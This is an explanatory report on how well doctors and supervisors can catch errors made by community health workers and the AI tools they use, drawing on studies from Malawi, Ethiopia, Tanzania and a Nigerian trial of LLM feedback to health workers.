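# Human oversight of AI tools used by community health workers: what medical officers can and cannot catch

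## Community health workers, their supervisors and the AI tools they use

Community health workers give basic care and collect health data in or near people's homes, usually with much less training than a nurse or doctor. For many rural families, they are the only regular contact with the health system. Governments, charities and companies now supply them with AI tools that suggest the next question, write up the visit or propose a treatment. Many of these tools run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text from patterns in very large amounts of writing. The usual safeguard is a doctor or nurse who checks the result. This supervisor's ability to catch errors depends on what the worker was able to notice, what information reaches the supervisor, and how much time the supervisor has to review it.

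"Community health worker" is a loose term. A World Health Organization (WHO) definition, quoted in *Informal mhealth at scale in Africa*, covers paid and unpaid workers who are not professionals and have some training, "if only for a few hours", but less than two years. In *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era*, Schleiff, Aitken and colleagues (2021) found that training ranged from a few days to three years across case studies from 29 countries. Graduates of the three-year programme, in Nigeria, fall outside the WHO definition, but most research still counts them as community health workers.

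### ASHAs and CHEWs

India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) receive relatively short training. The programme began in 2005 and has over a million members, all women. The National Health Mission's *Induction Training Module for ASHAs* describes the ASHA as "a woman selected by her community", who links people to health facilities, provides some care herself and helps people claim their health entitlements. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports three to four weeks of initial training, while *Urban community health workers in Punjab, India* (Dhaliwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports at least 23 days. Each ASHA then looks after about 1,000 people.

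An ASHA earns most of her income from payments for specific tasks, so she has to prove that she did them. Dhaliwal and colleagues describe an ASHA who ends a postnatal visit by taking a quick photograph of herself with the mother and baby as evidence for her supervisor. The photograph proves that the visit happened but gives the supervisor very little information about the care.

Nigeria's community health extension workers (CHEWs) take a three-year diploma after 12 years of school. A junior grade trains for two years, and a CHEW who completes a further year at a teaching hospital becomes a community health officer. CHEWs spend up to half their time in clinics and carry out 90% of deliveries in primary care, according to *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa* (Couper, Ray and colleagues, 2018). They work from National Standing Orders, which describe common conditions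 and their treatment and limit what a CHEW may do under a physician's supervision.

An ASHA mostly recognises warning signs, gives a few simple treatments and refers patients, while a CHEW routinely diagnoses and prescribes. A doctor who checks an ASHA's work therefore looks mainly for children she should have referred, and a doctor who checks a CHEW's work also has to judge the treatment. Results from one cadre should be applied to the other with care. Even more care is needed with results from Kenya's clinical officers, who are not community health workers. They hold a three-year diploma, complete a year's internship and practise fairly independently in clinics and district hospitals.

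### Who supervises them

An ASHA reports to an auxiliary nurse midwife (ANM), a government health worker with 18 months to two years of training. In Salumbar, the district of Rajasthan where Ramjee and colleagues worked, one or two ANMs staff a local clinic for four or five villages, and each ASHA usually meets her ANM there once a week. Many ASHAs also have a facilitator, who mentors about 20 of them through face-to-face meetings, as *Evaluation of a Positive Psychological Intervention to Reduce Work Stress* describes. Above the ANMs are India's community health officers, who have a bachelor's degree in nursing. Nigeria's community health officers have the same title but a different role.

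At the end of each month, a doctor, or medical officer, leads a review meeting at the primary health centre for all the staff of a sector: 25 to 30 ASHAs, five to seven ANMs and two or three community health officers. Ramjee and colleagues also report that an ASHA in Salumbar visits about ten households a day. At that rate, the ASHAs in one sector make 250 to 300 household visits every working day and several thousand between meetings. No doctor could go through them one by one in an afternoon, with or without AI.

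In Nigeria the Standing Orders place CHEWs under physicians, but often no physician works at the same facility. *We just have to help* (Ajisegiri, Abimbola and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2019 survey of 77 community health workers at 13 primary care facilities in four states. Only 36% worked in a facility with at least one doctor. Direct observation of their work was reported by 79% and a review of their health records by 71%, while 16% reported no supervision of any kind. The researchers picked the facilities for variety, so these are not national rates, but they show that day-to-day work "under the supervision of a physician" can vary widely.

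### The tools

Community health workers have taken up AI tools faster than they have been trained to use them. Last Mile Health, a nonprofit that builds community health programmes with African governments, cites a recent survey of just over 200 community health workers in 12 countries. Of those who answered, 80% already used AI tools in their daily work, half had received no training or only very brief training in them, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override a recommendation. The sample is too small to estimate rates for individual countries.

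Some tools prompt the worker with the next question to ask, based on the answers so far. ScopeAI, in California, guides an outreach worker through an interview in this way, and a doctor signs off on the result remotely.

A second-opinion tool comes in after the worker has written a plan. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025) describes one registered for trial in Kano, Nigeria. A CHEW submits a note with a provisional diagnosis and prescriptions, reads the LLM's comments and may then revise the note.

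Chatbots and voice hotlines answer whatever the worker chooses to ask. ASHABot does this over WhatsApp for ASHAs in Rajasthan. In Nigeria, the Community Health Extension Worker Assistant (CHEWA) does it for CHEWs who have no smartphone or internet connection. The CHEW calls a toll-free number from a basic phone, asks her question and hears an LLM's answer. PATH, a global health nonprofit, runs a study of the hotline with the phone-service company Viamo. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes the plan, which covers 100 CHEWs in the states of Kano and Oyo, with recruitment from 26 June 2025 until the hotline has logged about 3,000 patient encounters. A panel of medical experts reads the transcripts within the hour. If they judge an answer unsafe, one of them phones the CHEW with the correct information, and the CHEW then follows a set procedure to reach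 the patient.

PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) cites an earlier study in southern Nigeria as the reason for building the hotline. CHEWs in that study had good results when they could phone a physician, and *CHEWA* asks whether software could replace the physician on the call. No doctor takes part in the hotline conversations, but doctors read them as part of the trial.

With Ethiopia's HEP Assist, by contrast, a community health worker currently phones a call centre, where a clinical supervisor consults the AI tool and talks her through the case. Last Mile Health reports that the service had handled over 6,700 consultations by March 2026, and plans to give at least 1,800 workers direct access to the tool. In Zanzibar, the nonprofit D-tree has piloted a chatbot that supervisors use to prepare for their monthly meetings with community health workers, so the people who check the workers may also be relying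 on AI.

UNDP's *Designing AI for Equity* describes a pilot of a speech-to-record tool on U-WIN, India's digital immunisation platform. The health worker says who the patient is and which dose she gave, and the software turns her words into a structured record within seconds.

Image and measurement tools predate those based on LLMs. *AI system for fetal ultrasound in low-resource settings* (2022) describes software that estimates the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound video. The operator needs minimal training because she moves the probe across the abdomen in a fixed pattern and does not have to interpret the images. Researchers have also built tools that help ASHAs read rapid diagnostic tests.

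### One feverish child

Suppose an ASHA visits a family whose ten-month-old son has been hot since yesterday and has a cough. He had a short fit during the night, but his mother does not mention the fit because a relative told her it was nothing.

*ASHA Module 7*, an older training manual from the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, describes the assessment. The ASHA checks for four danger signs, any of which means urgent referral: the child cannot drink or breastfeed, vomits everything, has had convulsions, or is lethargic or unconscious. She finds out how long the fever has lasted, holds a thermometer in his armpit for two minutes and watches whether he bends his neck freely, since a stiff neck with fever may mean meningitis. Because he is coughing, she also checks whether his chest wall sinks in as he inhales and counts his breaths for a full minute.

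The first error can occur when the ASHA questions the mother. She may forget to ask about convulsions, the software may not prompt her to, or she may use a word the mother does not recognise (the manual calls for the local term). Any convulsions then become an omitted finding, which is a fact about the patient that nobody asked for, measured or wrote down. Only the mother knows about them, and nothing later in the chain contains any trace of them.

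The next step is measurement. At the boy's age, 50 or more breaths a minute is fast breathing, which is classified as pneumonia when the child also has a cough. He is taking 52. The ASHA counts for half a minute, misses two breaths while he wriggles, and doubles 24 to get 48, so he is classified as having a cold. A wrong age could cause a similar error. The threshold falls to 40 at twelve months, so a count of 40 to 49 is normal at eleven months but fast at thirteen.

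Someone then has to record the answers. If the ASHA speaks them, the software must cope with the noise of a real household. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) describes about 55 hours of conversation that 80 frontline workers recorded in homes, clinics and open village meeting places in Haryana and Bihar, with the background noise left in. Some transcription and translation errors are obvious to anyone who reads them. One ASHA's spoken question to ASHABot about a newborn's slow breathing (*saans*) came out as a question about a slow mother-in-law (*saas*), and the chatbot itself flagged a likely error. In a pilot, the software translated the word "ASHA" as "hope". A lost "not" or a changed digit is harder to notice because the sentence still reads normally.

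An invented entry is worse than a garbled one, and it can come from a tired person or from the software. New Lines Magazine's *India's digital health push is overworking its front line women* follows an ASHA in Maharashtra who, after hours of field surveys and then her housework, fills in government apps and updates her supervisors on WhatsApp. By then, she may enter "no convulsions" out of habit and not because she remembers hearing it. Language models also sometimes produce statements with no basis in what they were given, which engineers call hallucination. A blank beside "convulsions" might prompt a reader to ask about it, but a false "no" gives them no reason to.

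Advice can be wrong because the record is wrong or because the tool makes an error. If the record shows 48 breaths and no danger signs, a tool that follows the manual correctly will propose home care for a cough or cold, plus whatever the local malaria rules require. That advice fits the record but is wrong for the boy. The tool may also misread an accurate record, or use guidance that the ministry has since replaced.

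The supervisor sees a record of a ten-month-old with one day of fever, a cough, 48 breaths a minute and no danger signs, marked for home care. The entries are all consistent with each other. Often the supervisor will see even less, perhaps a monthly total or a photograph from the doorstep.

### Ways of checking

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person can check, change or stop an AI system's output before or after someone uses it. The term covers at least four different activities, and a programme may combine several of them.

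In record review, the checker judges the care from the written record alone. The CHEWA panel works this way when it reads transcripts. For the feverish boy, a reviewer could spot advice that does not match the recorded facts, or notice that the stiff-neck check is missing, but could not learn about his seizure because the record does not mention it.

Re-examination is a second, independent assessment of the same patient by a better trained clinician. In the Kano trial, a medical officer also sees each of the CHEW's patients. A doctor who did this for the boy could count his breaths again and ask the mother about convulsions in her own words. Re-examination requires a second consultation for every patient and a doctor within reach.

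Sign-off means that a clinician approves an AI-drafted plan before it takes effect, as ScopeAI's doctors do. The term also specifies who is responsible, but not what the clinician looks at. The clinician might only review the record before a deadline, or might ring the family first.

Under escalation, a human reviews only certain cases or questions, usually those the software marks as uncertain or risky. ASHABot, for instance, forwards to ANMs only the questions it cannot answer. Escalation saves the most staff time, but it relies on the system being supervised to select what needs review. Nothing obvious in the boy's tidy record would cause the system to escalate his case.

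A check can appear to be working but fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking, when one's own judgement would have done better. An ASHA may set aside her doubts about a listless child because the phone shows "home care", and a doctor who reads the AI's summary first may then find nothing to ask. Because earlier research had found that ASHAs tend to rely too heavily on AI, Ramjee and colleagues warned participants before the trial that the chatbot could be wrong.

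Oversight is nominal when a review exists on paper but the reviewer has too little time, information or authority to change what happens to patients. The fault lies in the arrangement rather than the person, so even a conscientious doctor can be a nominal overseer. If she must answer for several thousand visits, has only a sheet of totals to judge them by and cannot call a child back, her signature will not change the child's care.

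## Checking community health workers before AI: reading their records and watching them work

Health programmes had to judge the work of community health workers long before AI was involved, and the cheapest way was to read the workers' records. Research teams in Malawi and Ethiopia tested how much this method misses by also having clinicians examine the workers' patients. Their findings apply fairly directly to AI-written records, because someone reading those also sees only what was written down.

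### Malawi: the right treatment for the wrong diagnosis

In 2008 Malawi began training its Health Surveillance Assistants, salaried community workers with a tenth-grade education, to treat sick children in villages far from a clinic. A six-day course taught them to give an antibiotic for a cough with fast breathing (suspected pneumonia), an antimalarial for fever and rehydration salts for diarrhoea, and to refer anything more complicated. Cardemil, Gilroy and colleagues assessed 131 of these workers in *Comparison of Methods for Assessing Quality of Care for Community Case Management* (2012), published in The American Journal of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene's *Special Supplement on integrated Community Case Management*.

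A team of three surveyors spent a day with each worker. One sat silently through the consultations and noted what the worker concluded and which treatments she gave. Another, who had not seen the consultation, then examined the child in private, and the team took this surveyor's findings as the correct answer. The teams did this for 382 children. They also copied out the last ten cases in each worker's register, the book in which she logs her patients, and read eight made-up cases to her and asked what she would do.

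These registers recorded the worker's diagnosis and treatment but little about the child, so a reader could check only whether the treatment fitted the diagnosis. If a worker mistook pneumonia for a cold and treated the cold properly, the reader would mark the case as correct, and so would an observer who watched the consultation without examining the child. The figures from Cardemil and colleagues show how much this matters for each illness.

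| Children who received correct treatment | Observation with re-examination | Observation alone | Register review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough with fast breathing | 63% | 100% | 97% |
| Fever | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| Diarrhoea | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Any of the three with a danger sign | 26% | 63% | too few cases |

For plain fever and diarrhoea, all the methods gave similar answers, probably because a mother can usually report both. Fast breathing depends on a careful count. The re-examiners found fast breathing without danger signs in 58 children, and the workers had missed it in 24 of them. Eighteen of those 24 children also had fever or diarrhoea, so the worker may have stopped looking after finding one illness. The workers also recorded fast breathing in 47 children who did not have it. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between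 workers and re-examiners was 0.92 for diarrhoea but only 0.35 for fast breathing.

Workers made a different kind of error with the sickest children. They correctly identified 44 of 51 children who had fever with a danger sign, but most of these children still did not get the right care, usually because the worker did not refer them. Fever with a danger sign made up only 0.5% of register entries, compared with 13% of the re-examined children. The register entries were for earlier patients, so some of the gap may be real, but it is too wide to be due to chance. Cardemil and colleagues suggest that workers may have left severe cases out of the registers because they failed to recognise them or felt uncomfortable managing them. A supervisor who read only the registers would have had no reason to suspect a problem with referral.

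Register review did expose one common error. A child with a cough but normal breathing should not get an antibiotic, yet in 73% of such entries the worker recorded giving one. Malawi's earlier guidelines had allowed this, and the habit may have persisted. Anyone who knew the new guideline could spot the mistake, because the entry showed both the normal breathing and the antibiotic.

### Ethiopia: the same children, judged three ways

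Ethiopia's Health Extension Workers train for a year, receive a government salary and keep much fuller records. Their register has spaces for the child's signs, test results, classification, treatment and referral, so a reader can check the treatment against the signs as well as the worker's classification. In *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers*, Miller, Amouzou and colleagues (2015) applied register review, observation and re-examination to the same children, which fixed the main weakness of the Malawian comparison. They visited 103 health posts in 2012 and obtained both a re-examination and a usable register entry for 246 children.

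Re-examination showed that the workers had managed 63% of the children correctly, and register review put the figure at 66%. That is close enough for a health ministry that wants only an average, but the methods often disagreed about which children had received poor care. The published rates imply that workers mismanaged about 90 of the 246 children, and that a reader of the register would have spotted about 58 of them and missed the other 32. The reader would also have wrongly flagged about 26 children who had been managed correctly. The two averages were close because these false alarms nearly cancelled out the misses.

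A doctor deciding whether to call a child back needs to know about that particular child, and register review was poor at identifying individual errors in pneumonia and severe illness, both of which can kill. Ten of the 37 children with pneumonia received the wrong treatment, and register review found one of them. Workers mismanaged 25 of the 37 children with severe illness, and register review found 11. It separated well-managed from badly managed cases of severe illness no better than chance, even though its estimate of the share managed correctly, 32%, almost exactly matched the re-examiners'. It did better with diarrhoea, finding 24 of 35 errors. The samples for pneumonia and severe illness are small, but the pattern agrees with Malawi's.

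Blanks in the records were part of the problem. Workers circled the signs that a child had and left the rest unmarked, so the researchers had to read every blank as "not present". A blank beside "convulsions" could mean that the mother had said no or that nobody had asked her, and nothing on the page showed which.

Observation alone gave a correct management rate of 76% and missed about 37 of the 90 errors, slightly more than reading the register did. The observers had recorded the worker's classification and treatment but not the child's signs, so they could not check the classification. Miller and colleagues recommend that observers record the signs themselves and ask about any that the worker skipped.

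People may also work better when someone is watching. To test this, the researchers compared register entries for the observed children with entries for 298 children whom the same workers had seen before the visit. The entries showed correct management for 66% of the observed children and 68% of the others, which suggests that being watched changed the workers' performance very little. I would not put too much weight on this, because many of the errors a watched worker might avoid do not appear in the register.

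Re-examination takes a lot of staff time, which is why programmes use records instead. In Ethiopia, three health professionals spent a day at each post and saw an average of two or three sick children there. Only 45 of the 257 children had come of their own accord. The workers had called in the others, or the survey team had found them by going door to door. In Malawi, the clinicians left their normal duties for six weeks. But primary care records in poorer countries are often missing or not good enough to show what happened in a consultation, according to *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a systematic review.

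AI tools could improve the records, for example by requiring an answer about convulsions or flagging an antibiotic for a child whose breathing is normal. But a tool that bases its plan on the recorded signs, as in the case of the feverish boy whose breaths were miscounted, would also remove the kind of mismatch between signs and treatment that revealed needless antibiotic use in Malawi.

### Visits that never happened

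Some community health workers record visits they never made. *Automated Quality Control for Mobile Data Collection* (Birnbaum, DeRenzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a maternal health programme in Tanzania whose workers filled in forms on their phones. Odd patterns in the data prompted an investigation, which found that a significant number of workers were inventing home visits.

To test whether software could detect this, the researchers needed forms they knew were false. They gathered 25 of the programme's workers and paid them a small amount to fill in the usual form without interviewing anyone, answering as a client would. The workers produced 529 false forms in two and a half hours. The researchers compared these with 317 forms from 15 workers who had interviewed real mothers under close supervision.

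A brief look through the invented forms turned up no obvious shortcuts or misunderstandings, but as a group they differed from the real ones. Workers spent an average of 148 seconds on an invented form and 240 on a real one. They also reported recent diarrhoea in 35% of the invented households, against 5% of the real ones. Diarrhoea in a single household is ordinary, so a supervisor reading one such form has no reason to doubt it. Supervisors who read forms one at a time will miss the invention, because it is visible only when someone counts the answers across dozens of forms.

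In one of two approaches, the researchers trained standard machine-learning programs on forms already labelled real or invented. When the programs used all of a worker's forms together, the better ones caught 80% of the workers who invented forms while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of the honest ones. Single forms were harder to classify. With 10% of genuine forms wrongly flagged, the best program caught about 65% of invented forms if its data included how long each had taken, and about 55% if not. If one form in 20 were invented, roughly three out of four flagged forms would be genuine, so a supervisor would still have to ring or visit families to find out which were invented.

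The other approach needs no labelled examples. It compares each worker's pattern of answers with her colleagues' and gives a high score to anyone who stands out. It caught about 80% of the workers who made up answers when honest workers outnumbered them five to one, again with a 10% false-accusation rate, and 60% to 70% when the two groups were equal in size.

Birnbaum and colleagues then ran the comparison on 4,321 forms from the Tanzanian programme's normal work. One worker had recorded that 91% of her clients were not available, compared with 28% for all workers. Another reported that 89% of her clients wanted to know more about family planning, compared with 29% overall. These differences are good reasons to talk to the workers, but they do not prove fabrication. A worker may serve an unusual area or ask a question in her own way, and nobody established the cause.

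The detection rates are probably higher than they would be for real cheating. The 25 workers had no reason to avoid detection, and people paid to fill in forms together in a room may work unusually fast. The genuine interviews were also unusual, because the mothers had travelled to a central place for them.

A more basic weakness of outlier checks is that they look for unusual answers. They are poorly suited to catching the errors that matter most here, false "no" answers about rare danger signs, because "no" is the usual answer. Suppose one sick child in 50 has had convulsions. In 50 visits, a worker who never asks about them will record none and a careful colleague might record one, a difference too small for any statistical test to tell the two apart. If a language model filled gaps with the most likely answer, its errors would be just as hard to detect.

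Health workers can record bad data without being dishonest. Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues, who include researchers from Google and the Indian health organisation Khushi Baby, use the term "non-diligence" because the causes are often not deliberate and sometimes lie beyond the worker's control. DataKind ran more than 160 automated tests on community health records from Siaya County in Kenya, found a wide range of inconsistent or problematic entries, and drew up example reports for supervisors. Such tests can easily find impossible dates and contradictory answers, but an invented entry would pass them if it were consistent with the rest of the form.

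### Better supervision, or a better clinician

Finding errors helps patients only if someone then changes the care. In a separate analysis of Ethiopia's programme, Miller, Amouzou and colleagues studied meetings that reviewed workers' performance and gave them clinical mentoring. Children whose worker had attended one had 8.3 times the odds of being managed correctly. That can sound like a larger difference than it is. If 40% of children received correct care without the meetings, an odds ratio of 8.3 would correspond to about 85% with them.

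That would still be a very large improvement, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 29.5, or from 61% to 95% in the same example. The researchers also observed who attended the meetings rather than assigning workers at random, so keener workers, or those in better-run districts, may have been more likely to go. Mentoring looks promising, but we can't tell from this result how much of the difference the meetings caused. The meetings also included clinical teaching, so the result is little evidence that it helps to have a supervisor who only reads and signs records.

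The evidence for putting a doctor in the clinic is much stronger. *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2023) reports an experiment with the Nigerian government in 180 communities, whose public health centres had relied almost entirely on nurses, midwives and community health workers. Sixty centres, chosen at random, received a new medical officer for about a year, another 60 received an extra mid-level worker, and the remaining 60 received no extra staff. Comparing the first two groups helps separate the effect of a doctor from the effect of any extra worker, who might also help a busy clinic.

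The share of babies who died in their first week fell by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, or about a fifth, where a doctor arrived, but did not measurably fall where a mid-level worker arrived. The American Economic Association, which published the study, describes the effect as large enough to close the gap in newborn deaths between rural and urban Nigeria. The benefit was greater for babies whose mothers had spent more of their pregnancy with the doctor there.

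The finding has held up well. In *A Replication of “When a Doctor Falls from the Sky”*, McManus, Richardson and colleagues (2023) reran the original code and reproduced all the main tables. One of the original estimates, a fall of 0.69 points, had narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they corrected for a possible bias from analysing two interventions together, the estimated fall grew slightly to 0.75 points and was clearly significant.

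These doctors mainly treated patients. In the 2021 working-paper version, Okeke reports that they were present at about 72% of unannounced visits, and that they were more likely than the mid-level staff to follow guidelines, physically examine patients and reach a diagnosis. They also seem to have influenced their colleagues. The heads of the health centres rated them as more likely than the extra mid-level workers to have improved other staff's knowledge and skills and to have introduced new ways of managing patients.

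A rough calculation suggests that the doctors' influence on their colleagues may have mattered. The share of women whose pregnancy care came from a doctor rose by only 22 percentage points. For those women's babies to account for the whole fall in deaths, their risk of dying would have had to fall by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points from a baseline of about 3.6%. Most or all of the deaths among them would have had to be prevented, which is hard to believe. The doctors may have seen the women at greatest risk, or stepped in at births after someone else had given the antenatal care, or the other staff may have got better at their jobs. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

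Okeke's experiment does show what a doctor can achieve by working in the same building as less trained staff, where she can see patients and colleagues can ask her for help. A medical officer who re-examines patients, as in the Kano study, has some of those advantages. One who only reads records from a distance has almost none, and no clinic in the experiment received a doctor who worked that way.

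## Nigeria: doctors re-examine the patients of AI-assisted health workers

In the Kano study, medical officers examined every patient an AI-assisted CHEW had just seen, so they could judge the CHEW's plan against the patient as well as the notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026) knew of only two earlier studies that had tried LLM support in working clinics, and both had judged the care by reading records afterwards. In Kano, doctors who had met the patients saw almost no benefit from the AI, while academic doctors who read the notes of a selected group of patients saw a substantial one.

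### Two plans for each patient

The study ran in two private clinics in the city of Kano. CHEWs normally see patients at one clinic and doctors see them at the other, but from 30 January to 26 May 2025 every enrolled patient saw a CHEW first and then a medical officer. Twenty-one CHEWs and eight medical officers handled 660 visits. The team excluded emergencies, injuries, check-ups, scheduled procedures and births, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah.

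The CHEW took a history, examined the patient and typed a note with four parts: what the patient reported, what the CHEW observed or measured, a diagnosis and a plan. The plan could include conditions, such as giving a malaria drug only if the malaria test was positive. For ethical reasons, nobody acted on the plan.

The clinic's software then sent the note to a language model. The trial registration by Abaluck identifies it as the September 2024 version of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The team instructed the model to respond as a supervising doctor would, ideally starting with two or three short sentences of practical advice. It was to recommend only tests that the clinic could run and that were critical to the diagnosis or treatment. The instructions also included local rules. For example, malaria drugs required a positive test, and high blood pressure was a low priority unless the patient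 showed signs of a severe heart condition.

One sample reply is about a woman with a joint problem in her right leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The CHEW had planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The model's advice was to measure her blood pressure again, treat it before starting naproxen if it was still high, and check the joint for swelling, redness and stiffness. The team had trained the CHEWs to expect mistakes from the model and to follow only the advice they agreed with.

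The medical officer then assessed the patient from scratch, wrote her own plan, ordered the tests she wanted and treated the patient. Research staff had asked patients to repeat to her everything they had told the CHEW. Before each patient went home, research staff went through a list of symptoms with them and offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection if their answers made those conditions plausible. Only adults could have the anaemia test, and only women and girls aged seven or over could have the urine test. The results came back after the visit, so they could not influence the doctor's choice of tests.

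That evening or the next day, the doctor looked at the extra results, finalised her own plan and rated the CHEW's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The software labelled them A and B at random and showed her B only after she had rated A.

Until 25 February, however, a software error always put the original plan first. The team discarded the doctors' ratings from those weeks, which left 491 visits. The published results cover ratings for 450 of them. Comparisons that do not involve the ratings, such as those with test results, use all 660 visits.

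The doctors could sometimes tell the plans apart. When they guessed which plan had been revised, they were right 58% of the time, and they gave better ratings to plans they believed the AI had influenced. If anything, this bias would have favored the AI, and adjusting for the guesses hardly changed the results.

### What the treating doctors saw

The doctors judged 64% of the CHEWs' original plans to be less than completely appropriate. This was a strict standard, because a plan failed even if all it lacked was advice to rest. The doctors also had test results that the CHEWs had not seen. But they thought that 52% of the original plans could cause temporary harm and that 9% could raise the risk of permanent harm or death.

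After reading the AI's feedback, the CHEWs changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits, their diagnoses in 41% and their choice of tests in 33%. These changes lowered the share of plans with an error by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. By these doctors' standards, the feedback may have had a small benefit but is unlikely to have had a large one.

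The doctors also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose by following the CHEW's plan instead of the doctor's. They used fixed reference points from the analysis plan that Abaluck registered before the trial. In that plan, an adult loses two and a half hours from an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, nine weeks from untreated uncomplicated malaria, and 23 years from not getting the right antibiotic for septic shock. On this scale, the doctors scored the revised plan as worse than the original for about 14% of patients and better for about 18%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

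The AI may have prevented a few very serious errors. The paper's text reports a weakly significant fall of 1.1 points in the share of plans with the most severe expected harm, but the corresponding table shows a fall of 0.9 points and does not mark it as significant. A larger trial would be worthwhile, because a tool that changes little for most patients could still be valuable if it prevents rare but severe harm.

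Ratings of the separate parts of each plan help explain why the overall change was so small. Doctors found that the CHEW had missed a diagnosis in 43% of the original plans, and the AI's feedback did not reduce that share. It slightly reduced the share of plans that lacked a needed medicine (by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%) and the share that lacked care instructions (by 2.2 points, from 41%). It also raised the number of tests the doctors considered useless from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The model read only the note, so it was better placed to supply a missing treatment than a missing diagnosis.

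The researchers also compared the CHEWs' plans with the doctors' own, without using anyone's ratings. Before the feedback, 81% of the CHEWs' plans contained at least one drug that the medical officer did not prescribe, and 73% lacked at least one of her diagnoses. Both figures changed by no more than about one percentage point after the feedback.

### What the academic doctors saw in the notes

Three doctors from Bayero University and Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital, all with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, gave a further opinion on 59 of the patients. Two of them reviewed each case. They never met the patients, but they had more information than most record reviewers because they read the medical officer's notes and all the test results along with the CHEW's two plans.

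| The same 59 patients | Academic doctors | Medical officers |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after AI feedback | −15.8 points | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Original plans that could cause short-term harm | 50% | 90% |
| Change after AI feedback | −12.5 points | −5.0 points (not significant) |
| Original plans that could cause long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
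| Change after AI feedback | −8.4 points | −6.5 points (not significant) |

When the academics judged one plan less harmful than the other, they usually chose the revised one. The medical officers slightly favoured the original plans for the same patients, but this preference was not significant.

With only 59 patients, these estimates are imprecise. The medical officers' ratings are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in errors to a 6-point rise, so the true gap between the two groups could be small. The team had also chosen these patients because the medical officer had rated the original plan as very harmful or had scored the two plans very differently, which helps explain why the medical officers found errors in 93% of the original plans and the academics in only 63%. This difference therefore does not establish that a reader of the notes misses a third of all errors.

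However, the medical officers and the academics often disagreed about individual patients. Their agreement on whether a plan could cause short-term harm was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06 at best. On long-term harm, the kappa was about 0.3.

When Abaluck and colleagues went back through the cases, the difference in ratings seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI's feedback had led the CHEWs to do more for these patients, and the academics valued that more than the medical officers did. The researchers offer several explanations. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term danger. The medical officers had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. They may also have felt that such treatment did nothing for the patient's original complaint or mattered little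 to the patient.

The study cannot settle which group was right, because no patient received the CHEW's treatment, with or without AI. The two groups seem to have disagreed about how much good it would do to treat high blood pressure. Blood pressure readings were in the notes, so this is not a clear case of reviewers lacking information. The academics credited the tool mainly for its advice on high blood pressure, even though its instructions discouraged that advice by calling the condition a low priority.

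Still, a health programme that evaluates an AI tool only by asking experts to read the notes should be cautious about a good result. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, reviewers with and without clinical training also preferred the answers that Nigerian frontline workers produced with ChatGPT's help. In the Kenyan trial that WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes, reviewers preferred the AI-assisted notes, but the trial found no evidence of better outcomes for patients.

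The Kano team also tried another language model, GPT-5, as the judge. It rated 96% of the original plans as potentially causing short-term harm, compared with 52% for the medical officers. Its ratings, like theirs, showed no significant improvement in the revised plans. Because GPT-5 flagged almost every plan, its ratings are little help in deciding which patients a busy doctor should see.

### How well the CHEWs filtered the advice

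The CHEWs were the first human check on the AI, and they were not very good at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-5 list every change the AI recommended and judge whether it would bring the CHEW's plan closer to the medical officer's. The AI made 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the plan closer to the medical officer's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction.

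The CHEWs followed 34% of the recommendations. Of the ones they followed, 58% moved the plan towards the doctor's, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. The published averages can also be turned into follow rates for each kind of recommendation:

| Recommendations about | Followed when they pointed towards the doctor's plan | Followed when they pointed away from it |
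|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The CHEWs showed some judgement about drugs and advice to patients, but almost none about laboratory tests. They also usually did not go back to gather more information when this was recommended. Nearly a third of the recommendations concerned the patient's history or examination, such as measuring blood pressure again. The CHEWs followed fewer than one in four of these, although most were consistent with what the doctor had recorded.

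For a child like the feverish boy, a reminder to ask about convulsions could matter more than any comment on his medicine. GPT-5 classified advice as followed based on changes in the CHEWs' notes, so it would have missed cases where a CHEW asked the question but wrote nothing down.

In one case, sound advice led to a worse plan. A CHEW had ordered a malaria test for a patient and planned to give an antimalarial. The model's advice was to "ensure the malaria RDT test is positive" (an RDT is a rapid diagnostic test) before starting treatment. Instead, the CHEW deleted the test and left the drug in the plan. This patient turned out to have malaria, so the drug would have been appropriate, but the same edit would have given most of the other patients a drug they did not need. Like the needless antibiotics in Malawi's registers, this mistake is visible in the record.

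Slides that Abaluck's team presented in September 2025 suggest that the AI rarely helped with such mismatches. The team checked each original plan for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection in turn. In about 9% of these checks, the CHEW planned to treat without the necessary test or chose the wrong drug or dose. The AI's feedback barely changed that figure.

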